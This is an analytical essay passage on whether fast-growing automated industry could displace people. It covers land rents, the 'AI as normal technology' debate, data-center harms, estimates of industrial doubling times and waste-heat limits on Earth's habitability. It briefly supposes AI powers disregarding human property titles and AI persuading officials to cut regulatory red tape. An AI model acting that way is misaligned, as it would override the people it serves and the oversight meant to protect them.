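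Governments could tax the machine economy and share the proceeds. One percent of world output is about $140 a year per person now, and would be about $140,000 if output doubled ten times. In Trammell and Korinek's model, however, the rent on the land that grows one person's food would rise from $100 to about $100,000, so the payment would buy less than its size suggests.

Such payments would also depend on whoever held power. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten points out that workers today can refuse to work if the pay is too low. People whose labor nobody needs cannot bargain this way, and a government could halve the payments to those whose politics it disliked.

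The same problem applies to property, because a deed or share has value only while those with power honor it. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* responds to predictions that today's owners of capital will become a permanent aristocracy. It suggests that superintelligence might change the world so much that ordinary property relations lose their meaning.

AI powers at peace would probably want some property rules so they could trade with one another. They might respect human property titles to avoid casting doubt on their own, but they could also respect only each other's. European settlers in North America bought, sold and inherited land under detailed laws while their governments took it from the people who already lived there.

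## The views that growth is governable and that harm has already begun

Soares, Christiano and Greenblatt all reason about machines far more powerful than people. Two other groups start from today's economy. One expects AI's effects to spread slowly enough for laws and markets to keep up. The other thinks mines, power plants and data centers are already taking what their neighbors need.

### Growth at the pace of institutions

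The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the first view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, whose enormous effects took decades to arrive. AI's effects are limited by how fast developers can turn new methods into useful products, how fast people adopt those products, and how fast organizations then change how they work.

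In a later guide to the essay, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still runs on technology from the middle of the 20th century even though the delay in replacing it is very costly. They argue that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, so it could not remove them by improving its own design. By the same reasoning, a company whose AI designed a better solar factory would still have to buy land, get permits, connect to the grid and find customers. Governments could use zoning, pollution limits and taxes at each of these points.

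This forecast doesn't depend on AI progress slowing down. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and say they take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research (recursive self-improvement). In their first tests of this possibility, expert reviewers rejected the research papers written by leading AI agents. The earlier guide admits that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves self-improvement.

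Narayanan and Kapoor also decline to look very far ahead. They compare themselves to someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could have prepared for an industrial world but could not have predicted electricity. They therefore focus mainly on the next few decades, and say little about a world where industry already covers much of Earth's land.

### Weak links

Some economists have a more exact reason to expect slow growth. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model production as a set of tasks that are all essential, so that the scarcest task limits the total. Suppose machines could do some of the tasks in unlimited amounts, and those tasks now account for a share s of the economy. Output would then be multiplied by

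(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti use a low value, 0.3. If mental work accounts for a third of the economy, unlimited machine thinking gives

1.5^(0.3 ÷ 0.7) ≈ 1.19

The economy would grow by only about 19 percent in total, because it would still need physical work. But the gain would be 50 percent if σ were 0.5, and the economy would more than triple if σ were 0.75.

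Jones and Tonetti also simulate what happens as machines take over more tasks. If automation continues its historical pattern, average income in 2060 is only 13 percent higher than it would have been without acceleration. If machines throughout the economy instead improve as quickly as computers have, growth explodes by about 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) objects that the weak link in this model is human labor, which fully automated industry would not need. It predicts that robots will match a typical human worker around the end of this decade. After that, the main limits would be things like energy. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) concludes instead that human work could persist even with unlimited computing power, but only by assuming that at least one essential physical task is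 impossible to automate.

Jones and Tonetti suggest that people may keep some tasks for decades, such as running a kindergarten, comforting a patient with dementia at night and rewiring a renovated building. An economy that serves people needs all three. An industry that mostly built more machines would need electricians, or robots that could replace them, but it could expand without kindergartens.

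Slow growth in gross domestic product (GDP) could also hide fast physical growth. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) treats GDP growth and physical growth separately. If robots made steel and solar panels very cheaply while human care stayed expensive, care would make up a growing share of GDP and hold its growth down. The number of mines and panels, which determines how much land they cover, could still double every few years.

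Even a real bottleneck on growth might not protect people. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) notes that AI will not create more land or natural resources, which is a good reason to expect growth to slow. But if land became the bottleneck, industry would bid up rents, as in the earlier wheat example, and the shortage that slowed industry could also push people off their farms.

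Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, adds that weak links may delay the benefits of AI but speed up the risks, because damage to one link can stop the whole chain. Jones's example is an attack on the financial system, but food is also a weak link, because free software and cheap steel would not make up for a lack of food. In a talk with the same title, Jones says that AI companies do not bear the risks they create for everyone else, and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety work.

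### People who already live beside the industry

The view that harm has already begun is common among groups that work with communities near data centers. In *The Need for Transformative, North Star Policy*, the AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of large technology companies, calls the relationship between data centers and their neighbors "extractive." The institute argues that data centers use up scarce resources, pollute, raise energy bills and take public money, while the promised economic benefits do not materialize.

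Local Progress' *No Buildout for Billionaires*, a memo for local officials in the United States, puts figures on some of these costs:

- One data center can use 5 million gallons (19 million liters) of water a day, as much as a city of 50,000 people.
- Customers in seven of the 13 states in PJM, the largest US electricity market, paid $4.4 billion in 2024 for transmission to data centers.
- One site in Texas, which combines data centers with gas-fired power plants, has received air permits for 7.65 gigawatts of capacity. At full power, that would be about a seventh of the average electricity use of all the world's data centers in 2025.

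The memo is meant to help officials stop or slow construction, and its water figure is the amount a large site can use, which may be far above the average. Kauf's comparison of prices and demand also suggests that data centers do not raise bills everywhere. Most of the harms are externalities that fall short of displacement, because a family with a higher bill can usually stay in its home. A dry well or air that is dangerous to breathe would come closer to displacing people.

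Kate Crawford traces the social and material harms of AI back to the mines. Her 2021 book *Atlas of AI* describes AI as an extractive industry that depends on minerals, energy and cheap human labor. *How AI Fails Us*, which she wrote with Siddarth, Acemoglu and others, criticizes the goal of building autonomous systems that outperform people and argues that this goal tends to concentrate power and resources in an engineering elite. Such concentration would make displacement easier, since people with little power have trouble defending their land and water.

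Some people worried about present harms think that distant scenarios distract from them. Matthew Butterick, a lawyer who represents plaintiffs in copyright cases against AI companies, writes in *Big AI to humanity* (2026) that science-fiction scenarios mostly express fear and do not point to realistic policy changes. Kagan-Kans makes the opposite complaint in *The left is missing out on AI* (2026), writing that the political left has taught itself to hate, mock and ignore AI while others debate humanity's long-range future. Neither complaint shows that attention to one problem reduces attention to the other.

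Rollo is concerned about both. Rollo's organization, CASSE, campaigns for a steady-state economy, which stops growing and keeps its use of materials and energy at a level Earth can sustain. Humans and their livestock already make up 95 percent of the mass of all mammals, and Rollo blames a system that pursues growth for its own sake. Rollo calls AI risk "the apex of growth mania" because a few technology leaders are gambling with everyone's future to make the economy grow faster. Bloomington, Indiana, where Rollo sits on the city council, has passed a resolution for a moratorium on AGI.

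Critics of growth might hope that shortages will stop AI before it does much damage. A commenter on Rollo's essay used to think that running out of cheap energy might do this, but now expects technology companies to get "first dibs" on whatever is left.

### Whether expansion itself should stop

People who hold these two views agree that human decisions will shape how industry affects its neighbors, but they disagree about whether it should keep expanding. In slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan sums up the policy advice as "Improve resilience, promote diffusion." Resilience here means the ability to withstand and recover from harm. Promoting diffusion means helping people and organizations use AI, which would probably require more data centers.

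AI Now Institute's *North Star Data Center Policy Toolkit* (2026) is a guide to stopping what it calls "rampant" expansion. Its options for local governments include bans and moratoriums, as well as zoning, noise and water rules. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, is less opposed to construction. It warns that neighborhoods are becoming "sacrifice zones", but asks for conditions such as local hiring and renewable power.

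Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but object to preserving the status quo as a goal in itself, citing resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. The AI Now Institute would reply that large data centers mainly benefit the world's richest corporations. Part of this dispute depends on whether an economy can keep growing while its total use of resources falls.

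Kapoor and Narayanan's objection to drastic regulation leaves room for many environmental laws. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they call a policy extraordinary to the extent that it restricts an activity before anyone has shown harm, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. A limit on smoke from a power plant would be ordinary, because the harm is known and the plant causes it. A limit on total industry to prevent overheating many decades from now would be more extraordinary, because it would come before the harm. A review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend new work, notes that the normal-technology argument does not extend to laws on present harms such as environmental damage.

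Narayanan and Kapoor reject the assumption, shared by Soares and Greenblatt, that AI could end up beyond anyone's control. They think the usual idea of superintelligence is incoherent, and they expect people and organizations to stay in charge. If they are right, human survival will not depend on whether an AI cares about people. They also warn that drastic policies built around superintelligence could worsen ordinary problems such as inequality.

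Critics of data centers can accept that people will stay in charge and still expect harm, because companies run by people can be indifferent too. Their evidence also suggests that people cannot count on industry to spare them just because doing so would cost it little. Households paid the $4.4 billion for transmission, even though that sum is small next to the hundreds of billions of dollars that AI companies have spent. Regulators decide how to share such costs, so this does not prove that the companies would have refused to pay.

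### When industry grows faster than laws change

People who expect much faster growth reply that institutions able to manage today's economy might fail in one that doubles every year. Suppose a government starts work on a law when machine infrastructure covers 1 percent of farmland, and the law takes effect six years later. If the infrastructure grows by 1.3 percent a year, as world energy demand did in 2025, it will cover about 1.1 percent by then. At 17 percent a year, the recent rate for data centers' electricity use, it will cover 2.6 percent. If it doubles every year, it will cover 64 percent.

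The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, answers Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It argues that the most aggressive users of a technology set its pace, even if hospitals and courts are cautious. It expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and then to help its developers overcome other obstacles, for example by persuading officials to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor, however, predict that AI will not be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

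The AI Futures Project concedes that AI will face more barriers in industry, especially where companies have to build robots and refit factories. This matters because displacement depends on physical industry. But companies can get around some of these barriers without superintelligence. Local Progress reports that data-center developers seek permits in several places at once, use non-disclosure agreements to avoid public scrutiny, and move ahead wherever officials approve their plans fastest.

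The AI Futures Project also compares the dispute to early March 2020, when some people extrapolated the growth of COVID-19 cases and others trusted that very bad outcomes are rare. The first group was right about COVID-19, but the project acknowledges that other alarms, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910, proved unfounded. The comparison shows why waiting for proof is riskier when a problem doubles quickly, but it can't show which approach is right more often.

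A slow government can protect people living near a field if a company needs a permit before covering it with panels, but it can leave them exposed if the company may build freely until someone proves harm and passes a law. Kapoor and Narayanan generally prefer to avoid restrictions based on harm that has not yet happened, and they admit that the US government is bad at the ordinary lawmaking their approach needs. Their approach could work well if industry takes decades to double, but if it doubles every year, people would need limits in force before the growth began.

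## How fast automated industry could double

No large economy has ever doubled every year, mainly because each new factory needs people to run it. If machines could do all the work, including building more machines, that limit would disappear. Several researchers have tried to calculate how fast industry could then grow.

### Why the supply of workers limits growth

Suppose a country has 1,000 machines and 1,000 workers, and each machine needs one operator. Another 1,000 machines would stand idle, so the country has little reason to build them and uses most of its output to feed, house and entertain people. Americans consume about four-fifths of what their economy produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment, according to *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026).

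If robots could run the machines and build more robots, a second thousand machines would be worth having because they could help build two thousand more, and so on. Owners could put most of the output back into new capacity, and growth would depend on how quickly the machines could build more of themselves and everything they use.

Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, expects robot labor to be cheap. A robot that worked around the clock in place of people who earn $30 an hour would do about $260,000 of work a year. If it cost $30,000, it would pay for itself in six weeks. The $30,000 price is an estimate for mass-produced robots, based on cars, which use similar parts.

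### A growth rate for machines that build machines

In the 1930s the mathematician John von Neumann showed how to calculate the fastest rate at which an economy could grow if it reinvested everything it made. The calculation requires data on what each industry uses up and what equipment it has to own.

Imagine an economy with only two industries. A machine in a steel mill makes 10 tons of steel a year. The same machine in a workshop builds two new machines a year and uses 5 tons of steel for each. Machines never wear out, and nobody consumes anything. With 1,000 machines, half in each industry, a year's output is:

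Mills: 500 × 10 = 5,000 tons of steel

Workshops: 500 × 2 = 1,000 machines, which need 1,000 × 5 = 5,000 tons of steel

The workshops use all the steel, and the economy ends the year with 2,000 machines. Any other split of machines between mills and workshops would produce slower growth. With 200 machines in the mills and 800 in the workshops, for example, the mills would make only enough steel for 400 new machines.

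The von Neumann growth rate of this economy is 100 percent a year. If each new machine started work as soon as it was ready, growth would compound continuously and the economy would double in 0.69 years, or about eight months. If half the machines made goods for people instead, the economy would add only 500 machines in the first year.

For an economy with many industries, the same calculation takes the form

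x = Ax + Dx + gKx

Here x lists the output of every industry. For each unit of an industry's output, A gives the goods used up, D the replacements for worn-out equipment, and K the equipment needed. The von Neumann rate is the value of g at which some mix of outputs satisfies the equation with nothing left over.

### What the figures for US industry imply

Binder takes these numbers from input-output tables, in which the US government records what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points of the actual figure.

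The latest detailed tables cover about 400 industries in 2017. Binder adds robots and data centers to do the work of people and leaves every other production method unchanged. This gives a doubling time of about a year. The table below uses growth rates from Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a more technical series of posts. Each row also includes the costs and delays from the rows above it.

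| What the calculation includes | Doubling time with today's operating hours | Doubling time with plants running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Free labor | 14 months | 10 months |
| The cost of robots and computers | 15 months | 11 months |
| More expensive mining and energy | 16 months | 12 months |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 18 months | 14 months |
| Consumption by people | 36 months | 26 months |

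The delays average one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years to build. Materials arrive throughout construction, so their average wait is about half the building time.

Consumption cuts the growth rate roughly in half. Binder's article gives a shorter doubling time of 20 months for an economy that reinvests half its output, but that figure seems to leave out some of the delays and costs in the table. Binder expects owners to reinvest more than half, because companies and countries that reinvested less would fall behind their rivals.

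The results are not very sensitive to the price of robots. If robots and computing cost ten times as much as Binder assumes, the doubling time at today's operating hours rises from 15 months to about 25. But plausible estimates of the computing needed to match a human brain span a factor of 10,000, so a tenfold increase does not cover the worst case.

Energy is a more serious constraint. Building enough equipment to quadruple the economy would use up most of the world's oil. Coal would last much longer, but Binder notes that burning that much would be catastrophic for the climate. An economy powered by solar panels with four hours of battery storage would double in about 18 months at the costs expected for 2030, compared with 11 months for one that burns fossil fuels. At today's costs, Binder puts the doubling time closer to two years than one. It could be longer, since four hours of storage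 would not keep factories running through the night.

In the fastest-growing economy, construction would rise from 5 percent of output to 20 percent, machinery from 1 percent to 17 percent, and metal production to about 11 times its present share. These industries use a lot of land, ore and energy, so doubling this economy would probably put more pressure on its neighbors than doubling today's.

### Why the first doubling takes longest

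Today's economy has the wrong mix of industries for rapid growth. If the two-industry economy started with 200 machines in mills and 800 in workshops, it would have to put all its first new machines into mills. It would grow by 40 percent in the first year and 86 percent in the second, then double every year after that.

The United States similarly has plenty of shops and offices but few factories that make machine tools. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates the fastest route from the present economy to the ideal mix without reducing people's consumption. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months. Electricity output takes 4.3 years to double, because the power industry is already large and needs a lot of equipment for each unit it produces. The next two doublings take 1.9 and 1.5 years.

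Running every plant day and night would cut the first doubling of electricity to 2.4 years, but realistic construction delays would bring it back up to about four years. Binder's model has more than 20 million robots by the fourth year and hundreds of millions by the eighth.

If the whole world's energy use followed the slower schedule and then kept doubling every 18 months, it would double eight times in about 15 years. It would then roughly equal what solar panels covering all of Earth's land could supply. At the 2025 growth rate, eight doublings would take more than 400 years. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the model, which covers one country, and assumes that neither people nor shortages interrupt the growth.

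A simpler model in the same post shows how little the starting investment matters. About 13 percent of US output goes into buildings and equipment. If investors put all of that into automated industry, it would match the existing economy in about five years. If they invested only 0.1 percent of output, it would take about twelve. The second investment is 130 times smaller, but an industry that doubles about once a year can make up the difference in about seven years. A ban that stopped 99 percent of the investment would therefore delay the growth by several years without preventing it.

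### How much faster better methods could be

All these figures assume that robots work in factories designed for people. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates a doubling time of four to eight months if owners redesigned production around cheap machine labor, using only methods that exist or have existed. Owners could do without offices, payroll departments and drivers' cabs. They could also choose cheaper machines that wear out sooner, since a machine built to last 30 years would spend most of its life as a tiny part of a much larger economy.

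Nearly free labor would make some old methods attractive again. American industry has spent decades replacing workers with equipment, which saves wages but requires more machinery per ton of steel. A steel mill from 1947, with many workers and few machines, could then be a better investment than a modern one.

At such speeds, construction delays matter more. If equipment would grow at a rate k with no delay, then with a delay of L years it grows at the rate g that satisfies

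g = k × e^(−gL)

For example, if k is 100 percent a year, a six-month delay lengthens the doubling time from 8 months to 12. If better methods made the equipment four times as productive, the doubling time would fall to 2 months without the delay, but only to about 5 months with it.

Binder also estimates how fast the energy supply could grow with more advanced technology. This depends on the energy payback time, which is how long an energy system takes to produce as much energy as it took to build. A panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day has a payback time of ten days. Even if all the panels' energy went into making more panels, and everything else were free, their number could grow by no more than a tenth of its current size per day. The shortest possible doubling time would be

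0.69 × 10 days ≈ 7 days

Today's solar panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, partly because they have to survive outdoors for 25 years. Binder's minimal design would last only one year. It is a plastic film, weighing about 100 grams per square meter, that is rolled out across the ground and held down with steel staples. Including iron-based batteries and 1,000 kilometers of transmission line, the system would generate the energy used to make it in about ten days.

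After Binder adds the energy and time needed to build the factories that make the system, the shortest doubling time is about 16 days. Other versions of the design and longer transport delays give a range from roughly ten days to a month. The design depends on solar cells that nobody yet makes at scale and a battery catalyst that has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests.

This range is a limit on how fast one industry could grow, not a forecast for the whole economy. An economy can't keep growing faster than its energy supply, but it could grow far more slowly if robots, vehicles or computer chips took longer to make, which Binder thinks is possible. The film could also displace people as a side effect of a sensible engineering choice. Laying it directly on the soil would make it quick to install, but no crops could grow under it.

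### Robots and factories that copy themselves

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, divides the growth into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, for instance by watching and advising them through their phones. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this could double each worker's output, that better management could triple the output of firms, and that former office workers could double the manual workforce. Together these changes would raise physical output about tenfold. People would still have jobs at this stage, and therefore some bargaining power, but industry could already be using far more land and energy.

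Robots then replace human workers and build more robots. In the last stage, nanotechnology, extremely small machines build larger objects. Small machines can often work faster. One commenter on Binder's series calculated that a self-copying machine shop built at a fifth of normal size could double in about five weeks.

Davidson and Hadshar base their estimate for the robot stage on US manufacturers, which own about $2 of buildings and equipment for every $1 of value they add in a year. If manufacturers put all that value into new equipment, their capital would double in about two years. Better management by AI might reduce this to a year or less.

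Davidson and Hadshar also estimate how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. A robot that cost $100,000 and did $240,000 of work a year would take five months. But this leaves out most of the cost of new factories. An owner who normally spreads that cost over ten years would have to recover it in one if production doubled every year. After several more adjustments, they settle on about a year, though they call the work a rough research note and widen the range to "a few years" in one passage.

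They expect growth to speed up as manufacturers learn to make robots more cheaply. In their estimate, the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate itself doubled. Suppose it took three doublings and the first of them lasted a year. The time for each group of three would then be

3 years + 1.5 years + 0.75 years + … = 6 years

Mathematically, the number of robots would become infinite within six years, but physical limits would stop the acceleration long before that. Davidson and Hadshar get a rough idea of those limits from biology, noting that rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in a few days.

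Actual robot numbers are growing much more slowly. Davidson and Hadshar give six years for the most recent doubling. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry association, has since reported in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) that factories had 5 million robots in 2025, up 9 percent in a year. At that rate, the number would double in about eight years. IFR's *Executive Summary World Robotics 2025 Industrial Robots* (2025) reports average growth of 11 percent a year from 2019 to 2024, which corresponds to a doubling time of less than seven years.

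Factories installed more than 600,000 robots in 2025, 59 percent of them in China, and IFR forecasts 806,000 installations in 2029. Sales of professional service robots, which do jobs such as moving goods around warehouses, are growing faster, and rose by 24 percent to almost 250,000 in 2025, according to IFR's *117,000 Transport and logistics’ robots lead as top application* (2026). Humanoid robots are still rare. Davidson and Hadshar estimated in 2025 that manufacturers had made fewer than 100,000 in total.

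These figures show how far industry is from the 20 million robots in the fourth year of Binder's model. They don't measure how fast robots could reproduce, because people still build robots and factories buy only as many as they can use. Products in high demand can multiply much faster than factory robots have. The numbers of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all at times doubled about every two years.

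In 1980, a NASA summer study team designed a Moon factory that could copy itself, with a starting mass of about 100 tons. Robots would dig up lunar soil, extract metals and silicon, make parts and assemble a second factory, all using solar power. The team estimated that each copy would take a year, so one factory could become about 1,000 in ten years if every copy also copied itself.

Nobody has built such a factory. The team that designed it expected that 4 to 10 percent of each factory's mass, mostly electronics and other parts that are hard to make, would have to come from Earth. Doubling 1,000 factories in one year would therefore require importing at least 4,000 tons.

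### Objections to rapid doubling

Automated industry on Earth could have the same difficulty with complex parts. A single company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it relies on thousands of suppliers. Robots and data centers account for only about 2 percent of output in Binder's fastest-growing economy, so higher prices for them barely slow it. But a part's makers can be slow to expand even when the part accounts for little spending, and a factory can stand idle for lack of a component that costs almost nothing. At least some robots could use older chips, which more companies know how to make.

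Some tasks may also be hard to automate. Binder argues that workers freed from other jobs could do them. If people were still needed for one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold, or just over four doublings, before it ran out of workers. Binder expects AI to have learned the last tasks by then. The argument requires that most people can learn the remaining tasks. If AI still couldn't do those tasks after the 20-fold increase, growth would depend on human labor again, as in Jones and Tonetti's model of weak links.

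Narayanan and Kapoor argue that technologies spread slowly. Binder thinks slow adoption would only postpone the growth, and that a few years' delay matters little when nobody knows whether human-level AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. But those years would matter to people whose land is at stake, because a legislature could act in that time. Slow adoption could also lengthen every doubling if each new plant faced its own delays. The four-to-eight-month estimate in *The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes that AI eliminates all regulatory delays.

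Binder accepts that governments will slow the growth but doubts that they could stop it. If one US state banned the robots, a neighboring state could profit by allowing them, and the same applies to countries, so Binder expects that "someone would say yes." This is a stronger reason to doubt that a total ban would hold than to doubt that rules on where to build or how much to pollute would, because those rules would let a country keep most of the profit. The argument also assumes that countries that allowed the robots could get chips and machine tools from countries that banned them.

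Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, accepts that Binder has shown an industrial explosion to be possible but thinks one can learn very little from the analysis about how likely it is. Grilo considers disaster very unlikely, and in a reply to a reader puts the risk of human extinction in the next ten years at about one in ten million, without explaining the figure.

The distinction is fair, because a von Neumann growth rate describes what machines could do if their owners reinvested as much as possible. It doesn't measure how likely AI is to learn to do all the work, or how likely owners and governments are to choose growth. Binder similarly concedes in *The AI Industrial Explosion* that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation will not happen, and that they may be right. Binder does not think current AI systems are close to full automation,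 and has tried without success to get them to do Binder's job.

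## How much heat and land use people could survive

If automated industry doubled every year or two, its growth on Earth would eventually be limited by how fast the planet can shed heat and how much land there is. Simple physics gives a rough estimate of how many more doublings could happen before the heat or land use became deadly for people.

### How energy use warms a planet

A coal or nuclear power plant releases more than half of its fuel's energy as waste heat straight away. The rest becomes electricity, which also turns into heat as it runs through motors, wires and chips.

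Balbi and Lingam (2025), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, worked out how much a growing industry would heat a planet like Earth. Their model balances the heat going into the surface against the heat leaving it:

S ÷ 4 × (1 − A) + Q = τσT⁴

S is the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere, 1,360 watts per square meter. Dividing by four averages it over the whole globe, which has four times the area of the disk that catches the light. A is the share of sunlight that Earth reflects, about 0.3. Sunlight therefore supplies 238 watts per square meter, and industry adds Q.

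On the right, T is the surface temperature in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero) and σ is a physical constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. The factor τ allows for greenhouse gases, which send part of the surface's heat back down. It has to be about 0.61 to produce Earth's present average of 288 kelvins, or 15 °C. Solving for the temperature gives

warming = 288 × [(1 + Q ÷ 238)^(1/4) − 1]

The waste heat from today's human energy use, 0.04 watts per square meter, warms the planet by about a hundredth of a degree. Greenhouse gases and other human influences add about 2.7 watts per square meter, nearly 70 times as much.

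Because the heat that Earth radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, a small amount of warming sheds a lot of heat. Each degree takes about 3.3 watts per square meter. For 6 degrees, the waste heat has to reach

238 × [(294 ÷ 288)⁴ − 1] ≈ 20 watts per square meter

| Warming (°C) | Waste heat (watts per square meter) | Energy use (terawatts) | Doublings from today's 20 terawatts |
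|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20 | 10,400 | 9.0 |
| 12 | 42 | 21,500 | 10.1 |
| 42 | 172 | 88,000 | 12.1 |
| 85 (water boils) | 432 | 220,000 | 13.4 |

Balbi and Lingam compared their equation with a full climate model. For waste heat of 1.2 watts per square meter, a level projected for the United States and western Europe in 2100, the equation gives 0.36 degrees of warming and the climate model gave 0.44 to 0.54. The simulations come from *Integrating anthropogenic heat flux with global climate models* (Flanner, 2009), which found that waste heat in one scenario for 2100 warmed whole continents by 0.4 to 0.9 degrees. Present and projected 2040 levels of waste heat had no clear effect at the continental scale.

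People use energy unevenly, so global averages understate the waste heat in some regions. According to UCAR's *Anthropogenic Heat Flux*, waste heat in 2005 already averaged 0.39 watts per square meter over the continental United States and 0.68 over western Europe. Winds carry much of a region's heat away, so the equation would overstate the warming there. But people living near dense industry would still feel its heat several doublings before the rest of the world.

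### Why 6 and 12 degrees matter

Balbi and Lingam take the 12-degree threshold from research on heat stress, which suggests that that much warming would make large parts of Earth uninhabitable for people and most other mammals. The 6-degree threshold comes from models of how species depend on one another. If a plant dies out, the insects that feed on it may die out too, and so may the birds that eat the insects. In those models, rapid warming of about 6 degrees is enough to cause a worldwide collapse in biodiversity.

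At 42 degrees of warming, water vapor would rise high enough in the atmosphere to escape into space, and Earth would slowly lose its oceans. Astronomers use this threshold for planets in general, but it has little bearing on human survival because people would die long before warming reached it.

People in the hottest places would be in danger well before 6 degrees. *Observational and model evidence together support wide-spread exposure to noncompensable heat* describes how estimates have fallen for the warming needed to reach the survival limit, a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C. The researchers who proposed the limit thought it would take 5 to 7 degrees of global warming for some part of the world to reach it every year. Later studies with better climate models found that 3 to 4 degrees could be enough around the Persian Gulf and in South Asia.

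The 35 °C limit is optimistic because it assumes that sweat evaporates as well as physics allows. *Homeothermy, microclimate and heat tolerance* reviews laboratory tests in which volunteers' body temperatures began to climb steadily at wet-bulb temperatures of only 30 to 31 °C. *Validation of livability environmental limits to heat and humidity* describes tests during minimal activity in which the limit changed with the conditions, so no single wet-bulb temperature defines it. These tests show when the body starts to lose control of its temperature, which happens some way before death.

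Warming of 6 or 12 degrees would not necessarily kill everyone. People could move toward the poles or live in cooled buildings, if they had land to move to and could afford electricity despite demand from machines. Cooling their crops and livestock would be much harder.

### How the climate would amplify the heat

The equation keeps Earth's reflectivity and greenhouse effect fixed, but both would change as the planet warmed. Warmer air holds more water vapor, a greenhouse gas. Melting ice exposes darker ground and water, which absorb more sunlight. Changes in clouds probably add to the warming too.

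In the climate models compared by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), Earth without these feedbacks sheds 3.2 watts per square meter for each degree of warming, close to the simple equation's 3.3. With them, Earth sheds only about 1.16, according to *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks, and Climate Sensitivity*, an IPCC report chapter by Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues (2021). At that rate, 6 degrees of warming would take about 7 watts per square meter, and 12 degrees about 14. Industry would reach both levels roughly one and a half doublings sooner than the table shows.

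Even those figures may be too high. Forster and colleagues expect Earth to shed less heat per degree as it gets hotter. Part of the reason is that some infrared wavelengths now pass almost freely from the ground to space. In simulations from *Bridging Clarity and Accuracy* (2025), a study of how to model this radiation, water vapor blocks these wavelengths in hot climates. Forster and colleagues' range is also wide, about 0.5 to 1.8 watts per square meter per degree, so 6 degrees of warming could take as little as 3 watts per square meter or as much as 11. These figures count only waste heat, but carbon dioxide and other pressures would act at the same time.

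The oceans would delay the warming by only about one or two years if industry doubled every year. Heating the top 70 meters of seawater by one degree takes about 200 million joules for each square meter of Earth's surface. Twenty watts per square meter would supply that in about four months, if none of it escaped to space.

An industry with enough power could instead block some sunlight, for example with reflective particles in the upper atmosphere. Canceling 20 watts per square meter would require blocking about 9 percent of the sunlight that Earth now absorbs, which would also reduce the light that reaches crops.

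### Solar power needs less heat but more land

Coal, fission and fusion release energy that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel. A solar panel uses sunlight that was already arriving, most of which would have warmed the ground anyway. The panel adds heat only to the extent that it is darker than the surface it covers, because it absorbs light that the surface would have reflected back to space. In Balbi and Lingam's ideal case, a perfectly black panel that converts all its sunlight into useful power adds 0.3 watts of heat for each watt it supplies.

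Real panels do worse, because they absorb several watts of sunlight for every watt of electricity. Suppose a site receives an average of 200 watts of sunlight per square meter and its panels deliver 40. If the panels reflect 10 percent of the light and the crops they replace reflected 20 percent, the panels add 20 watts of heat per square meter, or half a watt per watt delivered. On bright desert sand that reflects 40 percent, they add 1.5 watts per watt delivered. A typical nuclear plant releases about 3 watts of heat per watt of electricity, including the heat released when the electricity is used.

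Solar power still warms the planet less, but it takes a lot of land. Binder's thin plastic-film panels would deliver 40 watts per square meter after losses. At that rate, supplying today's 20 terawatts would take about 500,000 square kilometers, roughly the area of Spain. Panels on all the world's cropland, about 16 million square kilometers, would deliver 640 terawatts. Panels on all land would deliver about 6,000 terawatts, slightly more than the 5,500 that ordinary panels would produce. The real total would be lower, since few places get as much sun as the sites Binder has in mind.

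If nuclear plants supplied the same 6 petawatts, their heat would warm the planet by about 10 degrees, according to the simple equation. Solar panels 10 percentage points darker than the ground would warm it by less than 2 degrees, but they would leave no room for farms. A fast-growing industry that used fusion to spare farmland could therefore still overheat people.

Industry could expand onto deserts and other barren land before using farmland. This land covers about 28 million square kilometers and could supply some 1,100 terawatts, nearly six doublings above present use. But the next doubling would need an equal area of additional land, more than all the world's cropland.

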